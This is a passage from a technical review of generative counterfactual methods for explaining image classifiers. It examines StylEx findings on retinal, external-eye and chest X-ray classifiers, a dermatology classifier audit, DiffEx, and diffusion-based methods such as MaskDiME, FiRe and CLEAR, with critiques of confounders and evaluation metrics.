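| Outside of the eye | Diabetes screening programme, Los Angeles | Cataract | 87.3% |
| Outside of the eye | Same | High blood sugar (HbA1c of 9% or more) | 70.2% |
| Outside of the eye | Same | Low haemoglobin (below 11 g/dL) | 79.1% |
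| Retina | UK Biobank, a British volunteer study | Sex | 93.9% |
| Retina | Same | Smoking | 70.8% |
| Retina | Same | High systolic blood pressure (140 or more) | 77.8% |
| Chest X-ray | Hospitals in India and the United States | Any abnormality | 96.9% |
| Chest X-ray | Critical care units in Boston | Black or another race, as patients reported it | 96.1% |

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. Doctors can recognise a cataract or an abnormal chest X-ray themselves, so those two tasks served mainly as controls. If the method had missed the usual signs there, there would be little reason to trust its other findings.

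The team meant to explain only classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, since a weak classifier may not have learned anything worth showing. Four of the eight classifiers fall below that. Those for haemoglobin and blood pressure come close, but those for smoking and blood sugar fall well short. The smoking classifier ranks a non-smoker above a smoker about three times in ten. A cue from such a weak classifier may still be real, but it can't be a very reliable sign of the condition, or the classifier would do better.

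The AUCs may also be slightly too high. The team reports them beside the counts for its tuning images, which suggests it measured them on those images, and it used the same images to decide when to stop training several of the classifiers.

### A changed search

The study has four stages: train a classifier, train a StylEx generator with it, search the generator for attributes that affect the classifier, and show those attributes to a panel of experts.

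Most of the classifiers had extra outputs for sex and for age over 60. The classifier for sex had only the extra age output, and the one for abnormal chest X-rays had neither. The generator's training used all the outputs. When an attribute raises the score for low haemoglobin, researchers can therefore check whether it also raises the score for "female", which would suggest a confounder. However, teaching a network to recognise sex may make it more likely to use signs of sex for its other predictions.

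The search differs from AttFind. In the supplement to the study, Lang and Cole-Lewis describe these steps:

1. Discard the 2,048 style values in the generator's first two layers, which tended to produce coarse and unrealistic changes. This leaves 3,904.
2. Take 1,000 images, half from each class. In each one, raise and then lower every remaining style value by four times its standard deviation.
3. For each style value, find the share of images in each class where the classifier's probability moves by more than 0.15.
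4. Keep the style value if this share is above X% in both classes, or above 2X% in one of them. The team adjusted X by hand for each classifier, usually to about 10, aiming to keep around ten style values.
5. Drop any style value whose effect is inconsistent. If raising it favours one class, lowering it should favour the other.

This takes about 7.8 million altered images per classifier. Four standard deviations is a large step. If a style value were normally distributed, the step would move an average image to a value that fewer than one image in 30,000 exceeds. As in AttFind, checking for a consistent direction helps remove changes that merely make the picture look odd.

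Unlike AttFind, the new search measures probabilities instead of logits, so it gives more weight to images for which the classifier's prediction is uncertain. It also keeps all the images throughout the search, so it can select two style values that have much the same effect.

### The panel

Across the eight classifiers, 42 attributes passed the search, but the panel had time to discuss only 15. One expert in each field chose them, looking for changes that were easy to see, distinct from one another and seemed physiologically plausible. The last criterion is questionable in a search for unknown signs, because a new sign may well look implausible at first. It also makes the proportion of familiar signs among the 15 a poor estimate of the proportion among all 42.

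Seven people reviewed the X-rays and eight reviewed the eye images. Each group had one or two doctors from the relevant specialty, two machine-learning engineers, two researchers who study social influences on health, a specialist in human–computer interaction and a scientist with experience across medical fields. The doctors first described what changed in five animated examples of each attribute. The social scientists then added their interpretations, and everyone read all the notes before a joint discussion.

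Having people from different backgrounds helped with the low-haemoglobin classifier. The engineers noticed eye make-up, and a doctor suggested that it was a proxy for sex. The wider panel saw that only black eyeliner was changing, and the social scientists asked whether the result would hold for people who have darker skin or wear eyeliner in other colours.

However, six of the study's authors took part in the panel sessions, so the review was not independent. Panel members also saw how each change moved the prediction, which makes it easier to find an explanation that fits. It would have been a stronger test to ask an independent group to guess which way each change moved the prediction before showing them the answer.

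### Signs that doctors already knew

Seven of the 15 attributes were familiar:

| Prediction | Change that raised the score |
|---|---|
| Cataract | Spoke-like clouding spreads from the edge of the lens to its centre |
| Cataract | The red reflex, an orange glow of light returning from the retina, gets dimmer |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | The left ventricle of the heart gets larger |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | The space between the lungs widens or the aorta becomes more prominent |
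| High blood pressure | The small arteries of the retina get narrower |
| Smoking | The veins of the retina get wider |
| Low haemoglobin | The vessels over the white of the eye become less prominent |

The cataract result is reassuring but unsurprising, because clouding is what defines a cataract. The wider veins are more interesting because nobody looks at a person's retina to decide whether they smoke. The labels came from volunteers' own reports, so the classifier must have learned the association from the photographs. Earlier studies had already measured wider retinal veins in smokers, so there is independent evidence for the association.

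Even so, the classifier may be detecting cardiovascular disease rather than smoking itself. The panel noted that vein width is also related to cardiovascular disease, which is strongly associated with smoking. Separating the two would require data on smokers without cardiovascular disease, who might differ from other smokers in other ways too.

### Likely confounders

The low-haemoglobin classifier responds to both eyeliner and the blood vessels of the eye, so finding one legitimate sign does not rule out other cues.

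As the eyeliner got thicker, the network's score for "female" rose along with its score for low haemoglobin. This fits the idea that eyeliner stands in for sex, but the network would probably associate eyeliner with women in any case. Testing the classifier on women alone would be more informative. If eyeliner still went with low haemoglobin among them, something other than sex, such as age, would have to be involved.

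A second case shows how easily experts can explain a result in either direction. The blood-sugar classifier predicted lower blood sugar when the corneal arcus was thicker. This pale ring around the edge of the cornea becomes more common with age. Before the medical experts knew the direction of the effect, they had expected the opposite, reasoning that a thicker ring suggests an older patient, whose diabetes is likely to be worse controlled.

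The panel then proposed that the screening programme was the cause. The programme refers patients with serious eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remain in it tend to be healthier. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age supported this. It is a good explanation, but the panel proposed it after the first one had failed. The classifier would also presumably behave differently on patients from outside the programme.

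The third case is the exposure of chest X-rays, on which the published article is inconsistent. The results section and the supplement report that over-exposed, darker images raised the score for "abnormal", but the abstract attributes the effect to under-exposure and the discussion to low exposure. The preprint has the same inconsistency. The results section is more likely to be right because it describes what the panel saw in the altered images, and because over-exposure does make an X-ray darker.

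The panel attributes the effect to portable machines, which hospital staff use at the bedside for patients too ill to stand in the radiology room. These machines produce images that vary more in quality, so a classifier could use exposure as a sign that the patient was in hospital. Lang and Cole-Lewis suggest training separate classifiers for bedside and standing X-rays. That would remove this shortcut, but exposure might also differ between hospitals. The training data combined Indian X-rays with an American collection selected to contain extra abnormal cases, so a difference in exposure between the two could have produced the same effect.

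### Race in chest X-rays

Earlier research had found that a network can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists are not trained to do. The panel discussed three attributes that affect such a classifier's score for "Black". More conspicuous bones raised the score, while larger upper lungs and higher collarbones lowered it.

None of these results shows a biological difference between races. Lang and Cole-Lewis stress that race is a social category, that genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them, and that medical literature still contains traces of scientific racism. Bones that look more conspicuous may be denser, and studies have reported differences in average bone density between groups. But age also affects bone density, as do nutrition and environment, which the dataset did not record.

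The panel classed the other two attributes as likely confounders. Large upper lungs are a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some studies report that this disease is less common among Black people, but others report that doctors screen Black patients for it less often, which would make the recorded rates unreliable. The panel knew of no racial difference in lung volume itself.

Higher collarbones lowered the classifier's score for "Black", the opposite of what the panel expected. Collarbones appear higher in bedside X-rays, and the panel expected Black patients to have more of these X-rays because they have higher hospitalisation rates in the United States. In this dataset, however, 68.9% of the X-rays of Black patients were taken from front to back, the usual direction at the bedside, compared with 75.9% of those of white patients.

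This difference is consistent with the effect but far too small to explain the classifier's success. Among all the X-rays in the dataset, the direction alone would distinguish those of Black patients from the rest with an AUC of only about 0.53. The classifier reached 0.961, so it must get most of its information elsewhere. Nine attributes passed the search for this classifier and the panel discussed three, so the published findings probably explain only part of how it works.

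### Two open hypotheses

The most promising candidate for a new medical sign is a paler eyelid margin, which raised the score for high blood sugar. The panel suggested it might reflect disease of the meibomian glands, which line the edge of the eyelid and produce the oily layer of the tears. People with diabetes have this disease more often.

That makes the idea plausible, but every patient in this dataset had diabetes, and the classifier was separating those with very high blood sugar from the rest. A difference between diabetic and healthy people is therefore not quite the right evidence. The panel also listed medication, irritants, hygiene and make-up as possible explanations. Make-up should probably be the first to rule out, because eyeliner is already known to affect another prediction from the same photographs. The blood-sugar classifier also has the lowest AUC of the eight, and Lang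 and Cole-Lewis state that eyelid colour alone would not be a suitable screening test.

The other hypothesis concerns the choroid, a layer rich in blood vessels behind the retina. Making these vessels more visible raised the classifier's score for "male", the reverse of what earlier research had suggested. The panel thought the cause might be specific to the dataset, UK Biobank. Short-sighted eyes often show the choroidal vessels more clearly, and pigment can hide them. The result could therefore arise if the men and women in the dataset differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation.

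Elsewhere in the article, Lang and Cole-Lewis say that more pigmentation raises the score for "female" and count this as further evidence that the sexes differ in this part of the eye. The two descriptions may refer to the same visual change, since more pigment would make the vessels less visible. But the result conflicts with earlier findings, so it is weak support for them. It seems better to treat the result as an unexplained property of the classifier until someone has compared men and women with similar pigmentation and eyesight.

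### Changes that experts could not explain

For some attributes, the experts could see that something changed in the animation but could not clearly describe it or say why it might matter. Lang and Cole-Lewis do not report how many such attributes there were, and selecting clear examples for the panel would have left most of them out.

This is a serious limitation for discovery. Doctors are more likely to have already noticed changes that fit existing medical vocabulary, so the attributes without a name may include the most novel ones. They may also include artefacts of the generator, and looking at the animations for longer may not be enough to tell the two apart.

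### An audit of skin cancer classifiers

StyleGAN works best on standardised images, and Lang and Cole-Lewis warn that it can struggle with ordinary photographs of skin, where the background, lighting and camera angle vary. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a different generator to study skin images in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), which they later published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

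The team audited five classifiers. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm 2018 is an earlier version of a classifier approved for use in Europe. SIIM-ISIC is modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition but has three networks instead of 90. The task was to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. The team used 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. It trained a separate generator for each combination of classifier and image type, ten in all.

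#### How the generator works

The generator is a modified version of the one in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, and it redraws an image x so that the classifier f gives it a requested probability. Training minimises

L_G = L_GAN + 3·L_rec + L_f,

where L_GAN penalises unrealistic images and L_f penalises the gap between the requested probability and the one the classifier gives. The reconstruction term is the average of

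‖x − G(x, c₀)‖₁ + ‖x − G(G(x, c), c₀)‖₁,

where c₀ is the range of probabilities that contains the original's score and c is the requested range. The first part requires the image to stay the same when no change in score is requested. The second requires any change to be reversible.

DeGrave and colleagues mainly changed the discriminator. In the original method, it compared a generated image with real images that had similar scores. Suppose most images with a high melanoma score contain a ruler, although the classifier ignores rulers. The generator could then make its "malignant" images more convincing by adding one. The new discriminator compares generated images with real images of any score, so adding a ruler no longer gives the generator this advantage.

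They conclude that every attribute that differs between the resulting images matters to the classifier. This is a little too strong, because the loss doesn't directly penalise irrelevant changes that the generator can reverse, even though the new discriminator doesn't reward them.

#### What the dermatologists did

For each photograph, the generator drew a "benign" and a "malignant" version. Two dermatologists compared these with each other instead of with the original, so that a defect the generator adds to every picture would be less likely to mislead them. The team first removed pairs that had visible artefacts or in which the classifier put both versions on the same side of its threshold. The dermatologists viewed the remaining pairs in random order, working independently and without knowing which version was which.

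They chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then listed every difference in their own words. The team counted how often each difference appeared across thousands of images, and in which direction. The team assigned a direction only if the attribute was stronger in one version at least twice as often as in the other.

These counts show how common a difference is, not how strongly it affects the classifier. Dermatologists could miss a subtle change that has a large effect, and a cue that appears in few photographs will have a low count even if it strongly affects the classifier.

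#### Desirable and undesirable cues

| Cue | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Recognised sign |
| Irregular pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Recognised sign |
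| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure, but absent from diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical ones | May indicate the part of the body |
| Skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | May indicate the part of the body, age or sun exposure |
| Pinker image | Depends on the classifier | Probably due to lighting or camera settings |
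| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in clinical images | Could be skin tone, shadow or lighting |

Lesion colour was the most frequent difference for every classifier, which is roughly what a dermatologist would hope. ModelDerm's response to colour was reversed in dermoscopic images, probably because its training included no images of that type.

Cues in the surrounding skin are more worrying. Brown spots shifted some classifiers' predictions towards "benign" and others' towards "malignant". If the spots were a reliable sign of melanoma, they should shift predictions in the same direction even when classifiers are trained on different data. The inconsistency suggests that each classifier has learned a chance correlation in its own training images.

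Roxana Daneshjou, one of the senior researchers, gives an example of such an accident in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024). If many of the melanomas in a training set happened to be on hairy skin, the classifier would associate hair with cancer. This could explain some of the results for clinical photographs. In dermoscopic images, however, hair usually had the opposite effect, so the same explanation would require hair to have been more common around benign lesions in those classifiers' training data.

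Darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference in clinical photographs, and it was most prominent for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The darkening sometimes covered all the skin and was sometimes limited to the edge of the lesion or to a shadow. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to lighting. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, partly because manufacturers have often tuned their cameras' colours for light skin.

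A classifier whose cues look medically sensible may still be inaccurate. Of the five classifiers, Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but others were better at identifying melanoma. None of the five performed satisfactorily on a separate set of 282 photographs with diverse skin tones and biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

The audit also explained some individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. Another false alarm occurred partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, a reason a dermatologist would be much less likely to accept.

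Because the two dermatologists could describe the changes in their own words, the audit could find cues that nobody had listed in advance. But it could still find only cues that they noticed and could describe.

### Testing a proposed cue

DeGrave and colleagues then tested one of their findings without the generator. They used software to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images without changing the shapes in them, and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower melanoma scores, by up to 0.17, while Scanoma gave them higher ones. Both changes were in the direction the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. This is much stronger evidence than the generator's images alone, because the team knew exactly what it had changed.

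The same kind of test could settle the direction of the exposure finding. Researchers could darken and lighten real chest X-rays and record the classifier's scores, which would take much less work than training a generator.

Most cues are harder to change in isolation. DeGrave and colleagues had no reliable way to add an irregular pigment network without altering something else. For shapes, researchers can specify in advance what a generator should change. *Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis* (2026) describes a diffusion model that alters the geometry of the vertebrae and discs in a spinal X-ray while preserving the image's texture. The classifier's logits rose steadily with the severity of the deformity. This method can test whether a classifier responds sensibly to a known sign, but it can't discover a cue that nobody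 has specified.

Comparing real images is simpler than altering them, but less conclusive. *MiMICRI* (2024), a paper on classifiers of heart images, discusses an earlier system, CheXplain, that showed users contrasting examples from its dataset. Participants pointed out that physiological features can look different in different kinds of patient. Two real X-rays may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the disease, whereas an altered image at least starts from the same person.

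*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026), a survey, describes a method that adds disease patterns to a brain MRI scan, or removes them, to raise or lower a classifier's confidence. These patterns correlated highly with the true ones. This is good evidence that the generator draws the disease realistically, but a classifier could still rely on only part of the pattern.

All these tests concern the classifier or the generator. Testing a proposed sign of disease requires measuring it in patients. Narayanaswamy and colleagues came closer to this when they measured the colour around the fovea, but they used photographs from the same research programme.

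Lang and Cole-Lewis left their eyelid and choroid hypotheses for future research. Researchers could test the eyelid hypothesis by photographing a new group of patients without make-up, having graders rate the colour of the lid margin without knowing the blood-sugar results, and comparing patients of the same age and sex. If paler margins still went with higher blood sugar, the association would be real. An eye specialist would then have to examine the eyelid glands to find out whether they explain it.

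## Can newer methods handle more varied images and name the features themselves?

StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier and each kind of image, and people have to name the attributes it finds. Most newer methods use diffusion models, some already trained on a wide range of photographs. One such method, DiffEx, starts from a list of attribute names.

### Starting from a list

Kazimi introduced DiffEx in *Explaining in Diffusion*, first released in December 2024. It relies on two general-purpose models. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, lists features that might matter. A text-to-image diffusion model, which draws what a written description asks for, then edits those features into photographs. The procedure is as follows:

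1. Show GPT-4 a few images from the domain, such as birds, and ask for every feature that a text-guided editor could change. The answer is a hierarchy, for example "beak", then "beak colour", then "yellow".
2. Take the broadest groups and edit each one into N sample images. DiffEx does this with LEDITS++, an editing tool, and Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used text-to-image model.
3. Run the classifier on the edited images and average its score for the class of interest.
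4. Keep the B groups with the highest averages, provided they exceed a threshold δ.
5. Edit and score the sub-features of each group, and keep those that score higher than the group itself.
6. Repeat step 5 down to the bottom of the hierarchy.

The average in step 3 is

f(s) = (1/N) Σ C(g(x_i, s)),

where g(x_i, s) is image x_i after the editor has added feature s, and C is the classifier's score.

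Keeping only the best few branches at each level is called beam search. It saves a lot of editing but discards everything beneath a group that scores badly. If one style of beard made a face look much older while "beard" in general had little effect, the search might never reach that style.

The search as described also favours features that raise the score. Adding glasses lowered the score for "young" in Kazimi's results, so finding glasses this way would require searching on the score for "old". The published rankings use the average change in score after editing.

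### What DiffEx found

Kazimi applied DiffEx to nine domains: faces, birds, wild cats, pets, leaves, retinas, food, places and clothing. A generator like StylEx's can't handle the last three, because the pictures contain many objects in no fixed arrangement. Adding a tractor or a dirt road made a classifier more likely to call a place rural. Removing caviar or plate decoration shifted the classification of a food picture from "fine dining" towards "fast food", and a V-neck made an outfit more likely to be classified as casual.

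The most useful finding, from photos of cats and dogs, is that adding a collar considerably raised the score for "dog", possibly because dogs wore collars more often in the training photographs. StylEx's list of features from the same photo collection doesn't include collars. That may be because StylEx was applied to a different classifier, or because its generator had no separate control for collars.

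The difference in classifiers affects the whole comparison between the methods. StylEx explained versions of MobileNet. For faces and leaves, DiffEx explained a classifier based on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, and for most other domains it explained convolutional networks of another design. Kazimi's comparison lists ten attributes per domain for DiffEx and between three and eight for StylEx, and concludes that DiffEx covers a broader range. But the StylEx lists contain only what its developers mentioned, and some of DiffEx's ten have hardly any effect:

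| Leaf attribute | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Base colour | 0.97 |
| Vein colour | 0.91 |
| Apex colour | 0.89 |
| Spots | 0.84 |
| Disease | 0.77 |
| Blight size | 0.16 |
| Spot colour | 0.10 |
| Texture | 0.07 |
| Discolouration | 0.04 |
| Orientation | 0.03 |

"Disease" is also a poor explanation of a classifier that separates healthy leaves from sick ones, because it repeats the label. The retinal list has the same problem, as its top entry, glaucoma, is a diagnosis, so a reader still doesn't know what changed in the picture. Another entry, cataract, is a clouding of the lens, not a feature of the retina.

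### How well the edits and names work

Kazimi ran two user studies on Prolific, a website for recruiting participants. In one, 50 people compared original and edited pictures and rated them from 1 to 5:

| Question | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit show the intended change? | 3.39 | 3.66 |
| Did only that feature change? | 3.16 | 3.20 |

Kazimi takes this as evidence that the edits caused minimal unrelated changes. But the ratings for that question are barely above the middle of the scale, so it would be fairer to say that participants were unsure.

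In the other study, 35 people saw a picture of a bird, an edited version and an explanation, and chose the relevant attribute from four options. They were right 53% of the time with Grad-CAM heatmaps, 76.5% with StylEx and 88.4% with DiffEx. But the DiffEx explanation named the attribute, while the StylEx explanation was the edited picture alone. The result shows that people do better when they are given the attribute's name, though about one answer in nine was still wrong. The result is weak evidence of which method produces clearer pictures.

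Kazimi also tested whether adding altered images to the training data could correct a bias, which Lang and Mosseri had only suggested. After 100 edited faces with fringes and make-up were added, an age classifier's accuracy on people with fringes rose from 68% to 96%, and a gender classifier's accuracy on people wearing make-up rose from 91% to 95%. The original training set had only 1,000 images, so 100 ordinary photographs of people with fringes might have helped as much, but Kazimi does not report that comparison.

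### A feature that nobody listed

DiffEx cannot find a feature that is missing from GPT-4's list. Kazimi acknowledges this and notes that the list may be least complete in specialised fields. A stronger vision-language model would probably produce a longer list, but it would still tend to name features that people already write about. For a retinal photograph, it would be more likely to suggest exudates than the faint lightening around the fovea that Narayanaswamy and colleagues found. DiffEx is therefore better suited to checking suspected cues than to discovering new ones.

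Even a listed name may not describe what changed, because the diffusion model uses it as an instruction and may not follow it exactly. If a request for a hairband also smooths the skin, DiffEx will attribute the whole effect on perceived age to the hairband. Kazimi recognises that such unintended changes could distort the scores, particularly in medicine, where a general-purpose model was probably trained on few relevant images.

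### From DiME to MaskDiME

Methods guided by the classifier's gradients need no list. DiME, published in 2022, was the first to steer a diffusion model in this way. The steering reduces a weighted sum of three losses,

L = λ_c · L_class + λ_p · L_perc + λ_1 · L_L1,

which penalise a low score for the target class, a difference in general appearance and a difference in pixels.

DiME was slow because, at every step, it ran the remaining noise removal to the end to get a clean image for the classifier. Starting 60 steps from a clean image, that takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 steps. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure of around 1,800 per picture. FastDiME, a 2024 successor, replaced these repeated runs with the one-step estimate of the clean image that Ilanchezian and colleagues also used on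 retinal images. It was much faster, but both methods tended to scatter changes over the whole picture.

Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, keep the one-step estimate and confine the changes to a mask. At each step, MaskDiME does the following:

1. Calculate how strongly each pixel of the current clean estimate affects the classifier's loss for the target class.
2. Select the top 5% of pixels for smiles, or the top 10% for other tasks, and slightly enlarge the selected area.
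3. Inside this mask, remove noise under the classifier's guidance. Outside it, insert the original photograph with the matching amount of noise.
4. Estimate the clean image again, and restore the original pixels everywhere except in a smaller mask that contains a half or a quarter of the selected pixels.

Step 3 can be written as

z_{t−1} = M ⊙ (guided step from z_t) + (1 − M) ⊙ (noisy original at step t − 1),

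where M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Because MaskDiME recalculates the mask each time, the editable area can follow a mouth as it widens into a smile.

In an ablation of MaskDiME, only 55.2% of images changed class with the one-step estimate alone. Making the guidance eight times as strong changed the class of every image but left visible artefacts. Adding the masks removed most of the artefacts, and every image still changed class. MaskDiME was also over 30 times faster than DiME.

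However, the mask is a kind of heatmap, so it works poorly for cues that span the whole picture, such as overall brightness. A mask covering a tenth of the picture can show only a small part of such a change. Guo and colleagues also warn that the gradients can be noisy on datasets with many classes, which puts the mask in the wrong place.

MaskDiME works on crowded scenes. It edited street photographs for a classifier that decides whether a car should drive on or slow down, and flipped the decision every time, in some cases by changing the colour of a traffic light.

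### Staying at one level of noise

At high noise, a diffusion model can make large changes but tends to alter too much. At low noise, it may be unable to make the change at all. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes 60% of the photograph with 40% noise and stays at that level instead of moving between the two extremes.

FiRe makes up to 15 small corrections to the noisy image. After each one, a network called Pixel Mean Flow predicts the clean image in a single step, and the classifier evaluates it. The next correction is

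Z_{k+1} = M ⊙ (Z_k − η_k · ∇L) + (1 − M) ⊙ Z_0,

where Z_0 is the original noisy mixture, ∇L is the gradient of a loss similar to DiME's and η_k is the size of the correction. The mask M keeps every region selected so far, because dropping one could undo a half-finished change. A second, softer mask limits which changes appear in the clean picture.

FiRe stops as soon as the probability of the target class reaches 85%. This keeps the change closer to the smallest one needed than a fixed setting does, such as the single λ used for the retinal images. Without early stopping, 99.9% of faces still changed class, but the pictures looked less realistic and more of their other attributes changed.

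Zeng and colleagues report that FiRe takes 6.37 minutes to process 1,000 small face images, or about 0.4 seconds each, about three times faster than MaskDiME. This time excludes training Pixel Mean Flow, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours per dataset on four graphics processors. A new network must be trained for each new collection of images, but not for a new classifier of the same images.

### When the classifier and the generator disagree

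Editing a compressed version of the image also saves time, but compression can blur details that should stay the same. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with flow matching, a method related to diffusion. The network predicts a velocity v, the direction from the current noisy image towards a natural one.

The classifier adds a push u towards the target class. If u points partly against v, following it fully can damage the picture, while removing the opposing part can leave the class unchanged. CLEAR splits u into a part parallel to v and a part at right angles to it, and uses

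û = u_⊥ + (1 − β) · u_∥, with β = −cos θ / 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1,

where θ is the angle between u and v. At 90° or less, CLEAR keeps the whole push. At 100° it removes about a third of the opposing part, and from 120° it removes all of it. With smiles, keeping the full push doubled the measured loss of realism, and always removing the opposing part reduced the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%.

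CLEAR also uses a Grad-CAM heatmap to choose where to edit and, after editing, restores the original pixels everywhere else. It uses published models, so it needs no new training for the faces and animals tested. On the same hardware, it was 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58 times faster than DiME.

### Names inside the generator

With MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR, the viewer has to work out what changed. Two other methods from 2026 are designed to build separate features into the generator.

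Oueslati and colleagues propose C-VCE, which puts a layer of named concepts in the middle of a diffusion model. Each unit in the layer stands for one labelled attribute, such as "smiling" or "beard". When a user changes "smiling" from 0 to 1, the model redraws the face with a smile. The classifier's gradients supply a mask, and an external classifier checks whether the answer has changed.

The concepts are again a fixed list, taken from the dataset's labels. The model also learns which attributes occur together, which can hide what a classifier would do. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, an earlier method that follows the classifier's gradients changed the beard classifier's prediction in 74.8% of cases. C-VCE changed it in 1.3%, mostly because it did not draw the beard. They count this as an advantage because bearded women are rare in the data. But it is a drawback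 for explaining a classifier, because unusual combinations help show whether the classifier responds to a beard or to a man's face in general.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, present DiDAE, which returns several pictures with one feature changed in each. A fixed, general-purpose model such as CLIP summarises the photograph as a vector z. DiDAE divides the space of such vectors into separate directions v_k, either by matching them to labelled attributes or by finding the directions in which the data vary most. It then fits a simple linear copy of the classifier, w·z, whose sign gives the class. To flip the copy's answer along direction k, it shifts z by

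δ = −2 · (w·z) / (w·v_k) · v_k,

which makes the new score exactly −w·z. A diffusion decoder turns the shifted vector back into a picture.

This formula can flip the copy's prediction along almost any direction, whether or not the classifier relies on it. Suppose w·z is 2. If w·v_k is 1, the shift is 4 units long. If w·v_k is 0.01, because the classifier nearly ignores that feature, the shift is 400 units long and the picture will probably be nonsense. The length of the shift is therefore as informative as the flip. An image that flips the copy may also fail to flip the original classifier. On synthetic pictures of squares, only 17.5% of DiDAE's altered images flipped both the original classifier and a separately trained imitation of it, compared with 6% for DiME and 36% for the best competitor. DiDAE's advantage is speed. It produces about 64 images per second, while DiME produces one every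 50 seconds.

### Measuring realism and closeness

Besides the flip rate, researchers compare these methods with several automatic measures:

- The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures realism. It runs real and altered images through a pretrained network and compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of its responses: FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½). Lower is better.
- Split FID (sFID) compares altered versions of one half of the photographs with the untouched other half, and averages ten random splits.
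- Face similarity and S³ measure closeness to the original. Each compares a network's summaries of the two images, with 1 as the maximum. The network for face similarity is one that recognises people.
- The mean number of attributes changed counts labelled features of the face, such as a beard, that differ after the edit.

Split FID exists because ordinary FID favors methods that paste back most of the original photograph. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would have a perfect FID of 0.

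The next table gives results for adding or removing smiles in CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. The table includes two other diffusion methods. ACE (2023) searches for an adversarial change through a diffusion model, then limits it to the pixels that changed most. RCSB (2025) edits one region chosen in advance.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | sFID | Face similarity | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
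| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| ACE | 95.0% | 3.2 | 20.2 | 0.89 | 1.56 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 3.0 | 20.0 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.5 | 18.1 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 2.0 | 17.9 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.2 | 17.4 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

FID falls by 88% from DiME to CLEAR, but sFID falls by only 37%, so much of the apparent gain in realism probably comes from leaving more of the photograph unchanged. This is still useful, because an explanation with fewer changes is easier to interpret. The differences among the three newest methods are small, and all three come from the same group at the Technical University of Denmark.

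Smiles are also an easy test for an explanation method. A smile classifier should respond to smiles, so adding a smile to a picture shows that the editing works but reveals nothing unexpected about the classifier.

ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, is harder because the animals appear in many poses and settings. The table covers two pairs of classes (a sorrel is a chestnut horse). Augustin and colleagues introduced DVCE, and Ilanchezian and colleagues adapted it for retinal images. FiRe has no results on ImageNet.

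| Method | Sorrel–zebra: flip rate | sFID | S³ | Cougar–cheetah: flip rate | sFID | S³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0% | 243.2 | 0.19 | 0% | 292.0 | 0.11 |
| ACE | 47.0% | 122.7 | 0.92 | 77.0% | 100.5 | 0.91 |
| DVCE | 57.8% | 43.9 | 0.62 | 99.0% | 54.1 | 0.70 |
| RCSB | 94.7% | 16.2 | 0.88 | 100% | 26.6 | 0.92 |
| MaskDiME | 99.7% | 39.7 | 0.94 | 100% | 46.3 | 0.93 |
| CLEAR | 99.9% | 31.3 | 0.96 | 100% | 35.5 | 0.96 |

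CLEAR flips the classifier's prediction on nearly all the images, while the earlier DiME flipped none, and CLEAR's edited images stay closest to the originals. RCSB still produces the most realistic animals by a clear margin, but on face images it needed about ten times as much memory as MaskDiME.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the viewer gets | Access to the classifier | Preparation |
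|---|---|---|---|
| StylEx | Separate attributes without names | Gradients | Train a generator for each classifier |
| DiffEx | Separate attributes with names | Scores | None |
| MaskDiME, CLEAR | One combined change | Gradients | None, if a suitable generator exists |
| FiRe | One combined change | Gradients | Train a network for each set of images |
| C-VCE | A change to a chosen concept | Gradients | Train a generator on labelled images |
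| DiDAE | One picture per direction | Scores | Train a decoder for each set of images |

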